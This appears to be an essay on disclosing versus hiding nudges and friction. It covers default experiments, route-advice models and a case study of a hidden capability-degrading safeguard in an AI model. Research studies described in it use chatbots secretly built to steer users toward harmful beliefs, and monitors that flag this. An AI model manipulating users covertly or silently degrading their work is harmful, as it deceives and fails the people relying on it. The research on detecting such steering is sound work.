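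The selection model instead estimates how a result's statistical significance affects its chance of being published. It raised the estimated effect to 0.40 because the fit implied that significant results were missing, whereas usually nonsignificant ones are. Bruns and colleagues take this estimate seriously because the method has done well elsewhere when studies differ greatly, as these do. But the reasonable corrections disagree too much for any of them to be a safe basis for policy.

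The benefit also disappeared when the reviewers looked only at studies that included a group with no nudge. In these studies, they could measure the effects of disclosed and undisclosed nudges against no nudge, and the two effects were statistically indistinguishable.

Some of the apparent benefit may also come from people responding to a request for help rather than to the explanation. The largest gains were in a mixed category of studies labelled "other", with an average g of 0.23. Bruns and colleagues point out that several disclosure messages in this category explicitly asked participants to help the researchers.

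Disclosure does not seem to have weakened defaults much in most cases, but the evidence doesn't show that it never does. Under the first correction, the interval includes a loss of 0.27 standard deviations, which would be enough to cancel the effect of many nudges.

The evidence also comes from a narrow set of situations. Defaults account for 103 of the 117 effects, and only two effects were measured in the field, both in a Dutch study of takeaway food. Bruns and colleagues list no experiment on a deliberate delay, so the lift's owner can't use their average to predict how passengers would react to an announcement about the doors.

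### Did people understand the notice?

Explaining a nudge can leave people's behaviour unchanged because they accept the nudge or because they never took in the explanation. *Transparency and nudging* (Michaelsen, 2024) shows that these two cases are hard to tell apart. In several experiments, researchers checked understanding with simple multiple-choice questions, and often only about half the participants or fewer answered correctly.

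People in the supposedly secret condition often knew more than the researchers had assumed. In one study, 71% of students noticed a default that nobody had pointed out, and most of those recognised it as an attempt to influence them. In two others, about a third of participants noticed a preselected option without help, and almost 60% did when a message drew attention to it. These experiments compared a group in which some people knew about the nudge with a group in which somewhat more people did. The difference in behaviour between the groups should therefore be small, even if knowing about a nudge has a large effect.

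Michaelsen also argues that a disclosure message can itself be a nudge. One team tested its message without a default and found that it still changed behaviour, apparently by more than the default did. Combining the two increased the effect further. The message may have put pressure on people by itself, which would make an honest default look more effective than a secret one.

In the most common version of these experiments, the nudge encourages people to answer extra survey questions without pay. The pressure to agree can be quite direct, as in a disclosure stating that by agreeing, "you guarantee that we will be able to accomplish our research objectives". Many of the participants came from online panels where researchers approve the work before people get paid, so they had an obvious reason to please whoever wrote the message. A tenant reading a notice from the landlord would not have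 that reason.

Participants also had little at stake, usually a few minutes or a small bonus they hadn't expected. Michaelsen singles out one exception, in which researchers nudged people to give away €8 of a €10 fee and found that telling them about the nudge didn't reduce its effect. People might still react more strongly to a disclosed default in a mortgage or an electricity contract.

Despite these problems, Michaelsen concludes that Bovens was wrong in one sense. Researchers have repeatedly given people a fair chance to learn about a nudge, and its effect has rarely fallen. If disclosure regularly provoked strong opposition, researchers should have detected it in at least some of these experiments. It is less certain whether nudges work equally well on people who understand them, though a few studies that checked understanding suggest they do.

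Michaelsen suspects that much depends on whether the nudge fits what a person already wants. An experiment in which people chose features for an apartment gives this some support. When researchers disclosed a default, fewer people kept the luxury features, but just as many kept the environmentally friendly ones. Disclosure may have little effect on a policy that people approve of and a much larger effect on one they think serves somebody else.

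### Warnings during a conversation with an AI

An AI adviser with a hidden, harmful aim is the clearest case of steering that people would not approve of. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) built an interface that exposes such an adviser during the conversation. They gave 488 people in the United States a chatbot, adapted from the one used by Shen and colleagues, that secretly tried to move each person towards a harmful belief. For instance, it nudged someone who asked about managing money towards risky decisions.

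About half of the participants also received warnings. After the chatbot's third reply, they saw a notice that the chatbot might be manipulative. From then on, a small tag appeared under any reply that used a manipulative tactic. Participants could click the reply to see the phrase highlighted, the name of the tactic and an explanation of the possible hidden motive. A summary kept count of the tactics over the whole conversation.

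Participants rated how true they thought a statement was, from 0 to 100, before and after the conversation. Their ratings moved an average of 15.3 points towards the chatbot's aim without warnings, but only 3.3 points with them, a reduction of 78%. Disclosure usually reduces the influence of defaults by much less.

The difference makes sense because an explained default leaves people with a choice they may be happy with, while Smith and colleagues showed people that the chatbot had a motive they would reject. The warnings also kept appearing during the conversation, so they were hard to miss. But the researchers tested the tags, explanations and summary together, so they can't say which helped. Some participants may also have reported smaller changes because a screen full of warnings made it obvious that the researchers expected them to resist. Michaelsen describes the same pressure working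 in the opposite direction.

Warnings affected people's trust in the chatbot more than their plans to follow its advice. On a seven-point scale, trust in its good intentions averaged 5.02 without warnings and 3.51 with them, a difference of 0.84 standard deviations. The difference in people's intention to act on its advice was 0.52 standard deviations. People who received warnings simply carried on with the conversation in about 40% of their messages and challenged the chatbot's motives in fewer than 5%.

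The warnings depended on information an outsider would not have. Before each reply, the chatbot wrote a private plan naming the tactic and motive it would use, and the interface displayed both. When Smith and colleagues tried to identify the tactics from the text alone, their AI classifier agreed with human readers barely more often than chance. Even two human readers agreed with each other only moderately.

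Someone studying a chatbot's replies is therefore in much the same position as an occupant timing the lift doors. An operator usually has better evidence, such as the controller's target and the log of each hold, so it can provide case notice much more easily than anyone else can reconstruct it.

An independent monitor can still help when the steering takes a familiar form. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) tested one with 150 people who used a chatbot to plan a trip to Paris and prepare a work presentation. The researchers scripted the chatbot to steer people at ten points, including one where it praised a hotel that cost more and had worse ratings than the alternative. The monitor was a cartoon dog beside the conversation that barked and showed a warning when a separate AI model detected manipulation.

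Without the dog, people followed 71.7% of the steered suggestions. With warnings they could dismiss, they followed 53.7%. Half of the people without a monitor chose the worse hotel, compared with 13% of those who received these warnings. Two other approaches had less certain effects:

- When people had to write a reply to each warning before continuing, they followed 63.0% of the suggestions. The reduction could be due to chance.
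- When people received a briefing about manipulative tactics before they started, they followed about 60%. This result was also short of statistical significance, but with only 30 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

The dismissable warnings changed behaviour without making people better at recognising manipulation. All participants could flag suspicious messages, but 80% flagged none of the scripted ones, and those who received the warnings didn't report more manipulation afterwards. They may have become more careful without being able to say why, or they may have started turning down suggestions just because a warning appeared. It is unclear whether the warnings helped people tell good suggestions from bad ones, because false alarms were common and the 53.7% covers only suggestions designed to steer people.

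Poonsiriwong and colleagues conclude that a monitor like the one they designed is a second layer of persuasion when it changes what users do without the users understanding why. A company with other motives could use such a monitor to steer users, so the researchers want independent auditors to check it as well as the chatbot.

A brief label may do less than an explanation. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite an experiment in which a chatbot promoted sponsored products. Fewer than one person in four noticed the steering, and the label "Sponsored" didn't significantly reduce its effect. In another study, people who correctly recognised that an assistant was steering them still often chose the product it promoted.

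### Finding out later

An operator who doesn't disclose the steering may keep its full effect for a while, but people sometimes find out. Michaelsen describes two experiments in which people thought less of whoever had set a default when they learned about it afterwards. Researchers who disclosed a default in advance generally found no such loss of regard. This suggests that people mind the concealment at least as much as the default, although the experiments are few and concern small choices made online.

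At the end of a chatbot experiment, Smith and colleagues told all participants that the chatbot had been manipulative and revealed its aim. Participants who were hearing this for the first time lowered their opinion of its advice, but they still rated the advice higher than those who had been warned during the conversation.

Both groups also lost trust in AI assistants in general, not just in the chatbot responsible. For infrastructure, this wider loss of trust could matter more than damage to a single operator's reputation. A tenant who discovers one deliberate delay may start to suspect that every slow machine in the building is being delayed on purpose, including those that are broken.

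How people find out may also matter. A message from the operator shows at least some willingness to be open. Michaelsen suggests that people could react more strongly if they notice an intervention and conclude that nobody meant to tell them. Tenants who learned about the door delay from a technician's report would be in that position. They would also have lost time they couldn't get back, whereas Loewenstein's participants could change their answers on a second form.

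### When a notice changes nothing

Suppose the building's owner puts up an accurate notice about the doors, and people still make 900 lift journeys a day instead of the original 1,000. That figure alone doesn't show whether the tenants approve. Some may have read the notice and be glad to save electricity, while others may have walked past without reading it. Some may object but take the stairs because the lift is still slow, and others may prefer to ride but now worry that colleagues will disapprove.

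Only the tenant who is glad to save electricity has accepted the policy on its merits. The tenant who objects can now complain to the right person, but has no more control over the doors than before. Leaving a default unchanged on a form is better evidence of acceptance than putting up with a delay, because anyone who understands the default can reject it with a click, while a tenant who rejects the delay still has to wait.

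The owner therefore needs separate evidence that tenants have control. The owner could ask a sample of tenants why the doors are slow, count complaints and record their outcomes, and check whether people who need an exemption can get one. If most tenants can't explain the delay a month after the notice went up, the owner has disclosed it only formally.

The evidence on defaults nevertheless weakens the usual case for secrecy, which is that openness will ruin a policy. In the experiments so far, it usually hasn't. Friction should be even less sensitive to disclosure than a default, since explaining a delay doesn't shorten it. But this is only a prediction, and tenants might insist on riding because they resent being steered, or complain until the owner restores the normal doors.

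The owner could test it cheaply by changing one thing at a time over several weeks. The figures below are invented to show the calculation.

| Daily lift journeys | No notice | Notice |
|---|---|---|
| Normal doors | 1,000 | 990, with a sign asking people to save electricity |
| Slow doors | 900 | 905, with the same sign and an explanation of the delay |

In this example, the secret delay prevents 100 journeys a day (1,000 − 900) and the announced delay prevents 85 (990 − 905). Explaining the delay reduces its effect by 15 journeys a day, or 15%. The normal doors need a sign too, because a request to save electricity could reduce journeys even if the doors weren't delayed. Without that sign, the owner would confuse the effect of the request with the effect of explaining the delay. The weeks should come in random order, so that holidays and hot weather don't distort the result.

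The test raises an ethical problem because it requires some weeks of unexplained delay. The owner could ask the tenants in advance to agree to a trial in which the doors will sometimes be slow, without telling them which weeks. The tenants would then know that a delay was possible, so the trial would slightly underestimate the effect of complete secrecy. The owner would still learn far more from it than from experiments on preselected answers.

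## Can a road network steer drivers by a published rule?

Researchers can calculate what would be lost by explaining route advice to drivers, using models in which drivers care only about travel time. Nobody has measured the equivalent loss for a lift's owner who explains a delay to passengers. The route calculations rely on information design, the study of how someone who knows more than others should share that knowledge when everyone will act on it in their own interest.

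In the version for roads, a planner such as a navigation service can see accidents and roadworks that drivers can't. It commits in advance to a published rule for what share of drivers it will send along each route in each set of conditions. Every day it checks the conditions and sends each driver a private recommendation. Drivers know the rule and how often each condition occurs, but not that day's conditions or the advice other drivers received.

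Drivers follow a recommendation only if, given what it implies about that day's conditions, they expect the recommended road to be at least as quick as any other. This requirement, called the obedience constraint, limits the planner to steering that drivers would accept while knowing how it works. Such steering isn't covert, because drivers know the rule and its purpose. The planner withholds only that day's road conditions.

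### Two roads

Suppose commuters choose between a steady road, which always takes 1 unit of time (say, 40 minutes), and a variable road, which takes x + s. Here x is the share of drivers using the variable road, so that road slows down as it fills, and s is 0 on a clear day and 1 on a bad day. Clear and bad days are equally common.

If the planner tells everyone the truth, nobody gains. On a clear day, the variable road never takes more than 1, so everyone uses it, and the traffic brings its travel time to exactly 1. On a bad day, the variable road takes at least 1, so everyone uses the steady road, which also takes 1.

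If the planner tells drivers nothing, they expect the variable road to take x + 0.5. Half of them use it, because both roads then take 1 on average. *On Optimality of Private Information in Bayesian Routing Games* (Ambrogio, Cianfanelli and Como, 2025) proves that full information and no information also give equal average times in larger networks if every road slows in proportion to its traffic and drivers use all the routes in both cases.

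A radio bulletin would do no better in this example. If it led everyone to believe the chance of a bad day was m, drivers would join the variable road until x + m reached 1, and they would again expect a trip of 1. The planner can improve on this only by giving different drivers different advice on the same day.

A planner who could simply assign drivers to roads would do this:

- On a clear day, the average trip takes x·x + (1 − x)·1, which is lowest when x is ½. The average is then 0.75.
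- On a bad day, it takes x(x + 1) + (1 − x)·1 = x² + 1, which is lowest when nobody uses the variable road. The average is then 1.

The best possible average travel time over both kinds of day is therefore 0.875. But drivers wouldn't follow this plan if the planner published it as a rule. Someone sent to the steady road would work out that the chance of a clear day was one in three, because the rule sends half the drivers there on clear days and all of them on bad days. For that driver, the variable road would take 0.5 on a clear day and 1 on a bad day, when it would be empty, for an average of 0.833. The steady road takes 1 on either kind of day, so the driver would switch, with no risk of a slower trip.

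To make disobedience costly, the planner has to put some traffic on the variable road on bad days. Let p be the share of drivers it sends there on clear days and q the share on bad days. Drivers sent to the steady road will obey if

(1 − p)² ≤ q(1 − q).

The left side is the gain from disobeying. On clear days, 1 − p of the drivers are sent to the steady road, and each could save 1 − p by switching. The right side is the loss from disobeying. On bad days, 1 − q of the drivers are sent to the steady road, and each would lose q by switching. Drivers sent to the variable road have a similar constraint, p(1 − p) ≥ q², which holds easily.

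The average trip takes 1 − ½[p(1 − p) − q²]. On a graph of p against q, this time rises with distance from the ideal point (½, 0). The rules that drivers will obey fill a circle of radius ½ around the point (1, ½). The circle's centre is √½ ≈ 0.707 from the ideal point, so the nearest rule that drivers will obey is 0.707 − 0.5 = 0.207 away, on the line between the two points. That rule has p = 0.646 and q = 0.146, and the average trip takes 1 − ½(0.25 − 0.207²) = 0.896.

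| What the planner does | On the variable road, clear day | On the variable road, bad day | Average trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells everyone the conditions | 100% | 0% | 1 |
| Tells nobody anything | 50% | 50% | 1 |
| Gives private advice under a published rule | 64.6% | 14.6% | 0.896 |
| Assigns every driver to a road | 50% | 0% | 0.875 |

The published rule shortens the average trip by 0.104 units of time, which is 83% of the largest possible saving, 0.125. If a unit is 40 minutes, the rule saves an average of about four minutes per trip.

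To get the remaining 17% through advice alone, the planner would have to mislead people. It could publish the 64.6% rule and secretly run the ideal one. Drivers sent to the steady road would stay there because they believed the variable road would take 1 on average, when it would take 0.833. The deception would shorten the average trip by about another 50 seconds.

### A delay compared with a toll

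A planner could also slow the variable road down, perhaps with a longer red light. Suppose this adds a delay of 0.5 on a clear day. Drivers now use the road until x + 0.5 = 1, so half of them leave. This is the ideal split, but it helps nobody, because those who stay spend 0.5 driving and 0.5 waiting, while those who leave spend 1 on the steady road. The added delay cancels all the time saved by lighter traffic, whether or not drivers know why the red light is so long.

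A published toll that drivers consider as bad as a delay of 0.5 produces the same split without wasting the time.

| Clear day | Share on the variable road | Trip on the variable road | Average trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| Added delay of 0.5 | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| Toll worth 0.5 | 50% | 0.5 | 0.75 |

Drivers who pay the toll are no better off than before, because they give up in money what they save in time. *Optimizing the Social Cost of Congestion Games by Imposing Variable Delays* (2014) points out that the usual calculation counts travel time but leaves out what drivers pay. The benefit to society is the revenue, worth 0.25 per driver here. The planner can return that money through lower taxes or better buses, but can't return time spent at a red light. The same toll also deters poor drivers more than rich ones.

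Drivers avoid the variable road on bad days anyway, so the planner needs a toll only on clear days. That toll brings the average down to 0.875. A planner willing to charge drivers can therefore gain the last 17% without deceiving anyone.

Friction can still be useful when the aim is something other than saving time. If the variable road runs past a school, the delay halves the traffic there and leaves everyone's trip time at 1. It could also cut emissions if the steady road is cleaner and idling at the light doesn't cancel the saving. The lift's slow doors similarly save electricity, but they also lengthen people's trips.

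A better-designed delay can also save time. The clear-day version of the example is known as Pigou's network, after the economist Arthur Pigou. Selfish driving there takes 1/0.75 = 4/3 as long as the best plan, the worst possible ratio when travel times rise in a straight line with traffic. *Improving the Price of Anarchy for Selfish Routing via Coordination Mechanisms* (Christodoulou, Mehlhorn and Pyrga, 2012) adds delays that depend on how busy each road is. With two roads, a simple version lowers the worst ratio to 5/4, and the best version to about 1.19.

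The example illustrates how a published rule could steer drivers. Suppose the variable road runs normally until half the drivers are on it, but any further traffic triggers a hold that makes everyone's trip there longer than 1. Drivers on the steady road then have no reason to switch, so traffic stays at half and the hold never happens. Because drivers never experience the hold, it can deter only those who know about it, so the planner would want to publicise it.

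### When honest advice is enough

The gap between 0.896 and 0.875 results from the particular numbers in this example. *Information design in Bayesian routing games* (Cianfanelli, Ambrogio and Como, 2023) gives an exact condition for when obedient advice on two roads can reach the best possible average. Let D be the variable road's travel time when empty minus the steady road's. D is −1 on clear days and 0 on bad days. Here, the condition is that the average of D² is at least −2 times the average of D. The first figure is ½ and the second is 1, so the condition fails, and no published rule for giving advice can achieve 0.875.

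Greater uncertainty makes the obedience condition easier to meet. If a bad day added 1.25 to the variable road instead of 1, a driver sent to the steady road would expect the variable road to take exactly 1, and the ideal plan would meet the condition. The driver still couldn't tell which kind of day it was, but would now lose time by taking the variable road on a bad day.

Ambrogio and Cianfanelli's 2025 paper with Como gives an example in which only the uncertainty changes. Both roads slow down with traffic. When empty, one takes 2 and the other takes either 1.8 + v or 1.8 − v, with equal chance. The average trip takes 2.4 if drivers have full information or none, and 2.395 − v²/8 under the best plan. By the 2023 condition, honest advice that drivers will choose to follow can match the best plan once v reaches 0.6. With v at 0.8, the saving is about 3.5%, which is less than on the commuters'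 two roads.

Cianfanelli and colleagues also prove that obedient advice always reaches the optimum when the two roads' travel times without traffic are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. This holds however strongly traffic slows each road. The 2025 paper extends the analysis to some networks whose routes share stretches of road. Its exact condition for those networks applies only when all drivers have the same starting point and destination and the best plan always uses every route.

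These results assume that drivers know the odds of every condition, draw the correct conclusions from the advice and want only to save time. They also assume that the planner sees the conditions perfectly and always keeps to its rule. The last assumption is a strong one for a private company, because a driver who sees only one recommendation at a time can't easily tell whether the service has changed the shares.

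Real services also depend on drivers to find out what the roads are like. *Optimal dynamic information provision in traffic routing* (Meigs, Parise and colleagues, 2020) models a safe road and a risky one whose condition is unknown until somebody drives on it. If the planner told everyone what the first driver found, they would crowd onto the risky road whenever it was good, and the first driver would gain little from having tried it. The best scheme that drivers will follow therefore tells only some of the others. This gives the planner a reason to withhold information even from drivers who know the rule.

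### Drivers who doubt the advice or don't receive it

The published rule in the two-road example has no margin for error. Drivers sent to the steady road expect exactly the same travel time on either road, so anyone who even slightly overestimates how often days are clear will switch. In *Robust Information Design with Heterogeneous Beliefs in Bayesian Congestion Games*, Hu and Ferguson (2026) study how far drivers' beliefs can differ from the planner's before drivers stop obeying. They prove that the best achievable travel time never falls, and may rise, as the planner allows for a wider range of beliefs.

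Allowing for some error in drivers' beliefs lengthens the average trip only slightly. Suppose the planner wants even drivers who think that 55% of days are clear, when the true figure is 50%, to follow its recommendations. Its best rule then sends 67.5% of drivers to the variable road on clear days and 15.3% on bad ones. The average trip takes 0.902 instead of 0.896, so the planner keeps 78% of the possible gain instead of 83%.

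Hu and Ferguson show that one kind of rule still works however much people disagree about the odds. It recommends the split that drivers would choose themselves if they knew the conditions. But for these commuters that split gives an average of 1, so a rule that works under any disagreement would give up the whole benefit.

A traffic service might not know what drivers believe. Drivers may, for example, favour motorways out of habit. Verbree and Cherukuri (2021), in *Inferring the prior in routing games using public signalling*, show that misjudging these beliefs can increase total travel time. They also prove that, under mild conditions, the service can work out the beliefs exactly by trying different sets of public messages and watching how traffic responds. Drivers in their model know how the service chooses its messages, so the service can learn about them without secret experiments.

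Some drivers won't use the service. In the two-road example, this doesn't reduce the gain as long as they make up no more than 14.6% of the traffic. Knowing only the odds and the rule, they would take the variable road every day, because its average travel time is 0.896. The planner already intends to have 14.6% of drivers on that road on bad days, so it can count these drivers toward that share and advise everyone else accordingly. If more than 14.6% of drivers ignore the service, it can no longer produce the intended split, and the gain shrinks.

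### Do drivers follow route advice?

*An Experimental Study on Learning Correlated Equilibrium in Routing Games* (Zhu and Savla, 2022) reports a laboratory test of an obedient rule. Thirty-three students at the University of Southern California each chose among three routes 100 times. Before each choice, they saw a recommendation, the possible travel times in five conditions, and a rating from 1 to 5 based on reviews of earlier advice. In theory, the rule would cut travel time by about 13% compared with drivers choosing without advice.

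The students followed about 87% of the recommendations, and followed them more often when the rating was higher. But the researchers had told them to use the rating to decide how often to follow the advice, and paid up to $10 extra to participants whose choices resembled those of earlier participants. The review slider started at 5, and 24 of the 33 students left it at that top score at least half the time, so the rating may partly reflect people's tendency to keep defaults. The experiment shows that people can learn to follow a rule of this kind, but it is weak evidence that they would do so without encouragement.

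The study also had no group that received advice under a secret rule. But Zhu and Savla report that in earlier experiments, mostly two-player games, a clear and shared understanding of how the recommendations arose was one of the main reasons people followed them. Publishing a rule may therefore make drivers more likely to follow its recommendations.

Drivers' ratings are a poor substitute for publishing the rule. In *Convergence in a Repeated Non-atomic Routing Game with Partial Signaling* (2022), drivers compare the advice with the alternatives after each trip, and their average regret determines how many ignore it next time. If the planner secretly ran the ideal plan on the commuters' two roads, the advice on a clear day would take 0.5 off half of the drivers' trips and add 0.5 to the other half's, so the average regret would be zero. On a bad day, both roads would take 1, so nobody would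 regret following the advice. The service would keep its good rating even though everyone sent to the steady road would do better, on average, by ignoring the advice.

The largest test on real roads took place around Amsterdam in 2015. *Evaluation results of the Amsterdam, Netherlands, practical trial* (Wilmink, Jonkers and colleagues, 2017) describes an app that spread drivers over several routes instead of sending everyone along the fastest one. The app took account of each road's spare capacity and the advice it had already given, and it could suggest a route up to three minutes slower than the fastest. Almost 20,000 people used it at least once. On the 15,577 trips for which the researchers could judge compliance, drivers followed the route advice about half the time and followed it completely on about a fifth of trips.

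That half includes trips on which the advice didn't make the route longer, so it doesn't show how many people would accept a longer route. The researchers couldn't detect any effect on traffic, because too few drivers used the app on the same roads at the same time and congestion was rising anyway. Using a separate traffic model, they estimated that total delay would fall by 2.4% to 3.4% if a tenth of drivers followed such advice, and by 21% to 31% if nine tenths did.

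It is harder to get drivers to knowingly give up time for others than to get them to follow obedient advice. Vosough and Roncoli (2024) list several studies in which fewer drivers followed advice meant to help others when it added more time to their own trips. *Assessing traveler compliance with the social optimum*, a survey using hypothetical choices on a real network, found the same decline. Drivers who follow an obedient rule don't lose time on average, but on any given day it still sends some of them the slower way.

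### Who gets the longer trip?

Under the published two-road rule, every driver can expect a shorter average trip, but somebody is on the slower road every day. With a unit of 40 minutes and a fresh draw each morning, a commuter's next 100 days would look roughly like this:

- On 18 clear days, the commuter takes 40 minutes on the steady road while other drivers take 26 on the variable one.
- On 7 bad days, the commuter takes 46 minutes on the variable road while others take 40 on the steady one.
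- On the other 75 days, the commuter is on the quicker road.

The average is about 36 minutes. Most people would probably accept that, but a parent who has to reach a nursery before it closes might prefer a reliable 40 minutes to a small chance of 46. The planner could let such drivers opt out, as long as there weren't too many.

The arrangement is fair only if all drivers making the same journey have the same chance of receiving each recommendation. Ambrogio and colleagues call such rules fair and restrict their analysis to them. If a service always sent the same people to the steady road, they would spend 40 minutes on every trip while everyone else's average fell. They would also learn nothing about the day's conditions from their recommendation, and would do better to take the variable road every time. They would accept this only if they didn't know about it, so personalising the rule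 in this way would make secrecy necessary again.

A learning system could drift towards such a rule without anyone choosing it. *Route Recommendations for Traffic Management Under Learned Partial Driver Compliance* (2025) describes a system that estimates how likely drivers are to follow advice and adjusts its recommendations accordingly. In simulations, average travel time came within 2% of the result under perfect compliance. The system did only 0.2% better than one that assumed everyone would comply, although the researchers expect a larger advantage in more complex networks. If such a system could tell individual drivers apart, its optimisation would favour giving the longer trips to those who usually follow its advice. A published rule should therefore state each driver's chance of getting the slower road as well as the overall shares, so that drivers can compare it with their own trips.

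## When is secrecy defended, and do the defences hold?

The most serious defence of covert friction is that some people would use knowledge of a system's rules to evade them. A bank that tells every customer which payments it stops also tells thieves with stolen cards. By contrast, a navigation service can publish its rule for advising drivers because, if the rule is well designed, no driver gains by disobeying it. Defenders of covert friction also argue that people would ignore constant notices, and that harm to third parties can outweigh a user's claim to know.

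An operator can keep three things secret. A bank, for example, could hide its rule of delaying suspicious payments, the fact that it is delaying a particular payment, or technical details such as the amounts that arouse suspicion. A good reason for hiding the amounts may not justify hiding the rule.

### How much secrecy does each argument need?

A bank can tell customers that it checks large payments, since most already expect fraud checks and knowing about them may deter some thieves. But it has to keep the threshold secret, because if it announced that it checked every payment over $900, thieves would pay $890. Whether it should hide a particular check from the customer depends on whom it suspects. If it thinks someone has stolen the customer's card, it can ask the customer about the payment through a phone number the thief doesn't control. If it suspects the customer of laundering money,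 a message could prompt them to move the rest of it, so the bank has a reason to stay silent, but only until the investigation ends.

The worry about constant notices is also reasonable, since people who see a warning at every step soon stop reading. Social media software decides how widely to show every post, and nobody would want a message about each decision. But a platform can also restrict an account so that its posts rarely reach other people, while the owner sees nothing unusual. That restriction is a single event, and the platform could record it on a page the owner can check. Platforms can avoid sending too many notices by grouping them or putting them somewhere sensible, without hiding anything.

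Platforms have a better defence of hidden limits, because a spammer who learns about a restriction will open a new account. However, someone who runs a thousand accounts can use one to check whether another's posts are visible. Ordinary users are much less likely to think of that, so the secrecy may last longest against them, even though they were not its intended target.

Preventing harm to third parties can justify slowing a user down. If holding a payment for a day stops a thief from emptying a pensioner's account, the delay does not wrong the thief. This argument assumes that the bank has identified the right person. Justifying a hidden delay also requires showing that an open one would allow harm that the hidden one would prevent.

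| Argument for secrecy | Does it need a secret rule? | A secret instance? | Secret technical details? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A warned adversary will evade the friction | Rarely | Sometimes, for a limited time | Usually |
| People would ignore constant notices | No | No, if people can look up a record | No |
| Harm to others outweighs the claim to know | Only if publishing the rule would cause the harm | Only if a notice would let the harm happen | Often |

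### The hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the public version of its most capable model, on June 9, 2026. When a request touched on dangerous areas of biology or cybersecurity, the service passed it to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, and told the user. For a narrow set of requests about frontier AI development, such as those about infrastructure for training large models or the design of AI chips, Fable 5 would still answer, but Anthropic would deliberately make the model's help less effective without telling the user.

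According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, the policy appeared on page 13 of the model's 319-page system card, a document of safety tests and disclosures. Anthropic has since replaced the passage, but Willison (2026) copied much of the original in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. In the original, Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. In a longer excerpt, quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic added that Claude would "still respond helpfully to user requests".

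News reports differ on what the safeguard did. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, describes Fable 5 as silently switching to a less capable model. The original policy ruled out such a switch, and the revised version of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) confirms that the first safeguard changed the model's capabilities while it was running. The distinction matters to users because a silent switch would have given them a weaker model's best attempt, while the actual policy gave them an answer that Anthropic had deliberately made worse.

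Anthropic's main stated reason was safety. It feared that Fable 5 would help other developers build similarly dangerous systems without comparable safeguards, although it was uncertain how severe this risk was. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to build competing models, but a ban does little to stop people willing to break it. After the policy became controversial, a spokesperson told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the company also wanted to stop foreign adversaries from using Claude to catch up with the United States in AI chips and software.

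Anthropic disclosed the general rule, its purpose and, in outline, its technique by publishing the passage, but it did not tell users when the safeguard was being applied to them. The safeguard therefore had policy disclosure but no case notice, like the subliminal carrots in Bovens's thought experiment. Even the policy disclosure was limited, because it was on page 13 of a system card, which few customers read before asking for help with their code.

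The safeguard was worse than the slow lift doors in one respect, because a lift passenger notices the wait. A researcher who doesn't notice that an answer is poor has no reason to try another model, and may build on the answer for weeks. Friction of this kind makes people fail at what they are doing more than it steers them towards an alternative.

### The objections and the reversal

Criticism began within hours. Nathan Lambert, who builds open AI models, wrote in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that he could no longer trust the best available model in his own field. He objected to misleading users, and asked why requests about AI research didn't trigger a visible downgrade as biology and cybersecurity requests did. He didn't dispute Anthropic's right to restrict its product, and he called the visible biology and cybersecurity blocks intellectually consistent.

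Other critics doubted the motive. According to *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026), the policy analyst Dean Ball called the policy "secret sabotage" and said it strengthened the argument that AI safety is an excuse for monopoly. Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic would still use its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else. Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, feared that the safeguard would make the model less helpful with the AI side of research into cancer and Alzheimer's disease.

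Hidden weakening also makes AI models harder to measure. Understanding AI reports a worry that academics would be unable to benchmark Fable 5. A low score could reflect either the model's ability or the safeguard. The system card assesses the risk that a misaligned Claude might undermine research at other AI developers. A researcher who received faulty code could not have told whether the model was misbehaving, had made an ordinary mistake or was under Anthropic's restriction.

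Anthropic gave way on June 10, the day after the release. Its statement, most of which appears in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026), promised that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, as flagged biology and cybersecurity requests already did. Developers using Anthropic's API would instead get a refusal with a reason. Anthropic apologised for "the wrong tradeoff" and revised the system card on June 11. It kept the restriction itself, which disappointed Willison, who wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals.

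### What did visibility cost?

Anthropic explained that users can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, and making it robust takes time. A hidden safeguard could be narrower, which let the company release the model quickly with very few false positives (harmless requests flagged by mistake). The company warned that users might see more false positives after the change.

Mowshowitz explains that a notice shows people who want to evade a safeguard exactly which requests trigger it. They can reword a blocked request until the notice disappears, and so learn what the safeguard allows. The operator then has to block a wider range of requests, including more harmless ones. Mowshowitz accepts this argument but still thinks the hidden version was unacceptable, because anyone who gets an odd answer about machine learning may suspect sabotage. He thinks visibly downgrading ten times as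 many requests would do less damage than leaving a large share of organisations wondering whether their answers had been sabotaged.

He also points out that every AI company restricts some answers in ways users can't see, because training discourages a model from doing many things that are never announced. The comparison is partly fair, since a company may not know everything its training has discouraged. But Anthropic knew about this restriction and had already built notices for the others.

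Those other notices also weaken the argument that secrecy protects third parties. Anthropic told users when its biology and cybersecurity safeguards acted, even though it feared that misuse in those fields could be catastrophic. The safeguard it hid was for a risk whose severity it called uncertain. The case for hiding it therefore rested on getting a narrow safeguard ready quickly, which is a weaker reason than preventing a disaster.

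Visible safeguards made embarrassing mistakes. On June 10, a writer at Understanding AI asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" and the service downgraded the request. By the time the writer's article appeared, the same question got a normal answer. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. That safeguard was separate from the one for frontier AI development, but the update shows that a visible safeguard can become less disruptive after release.

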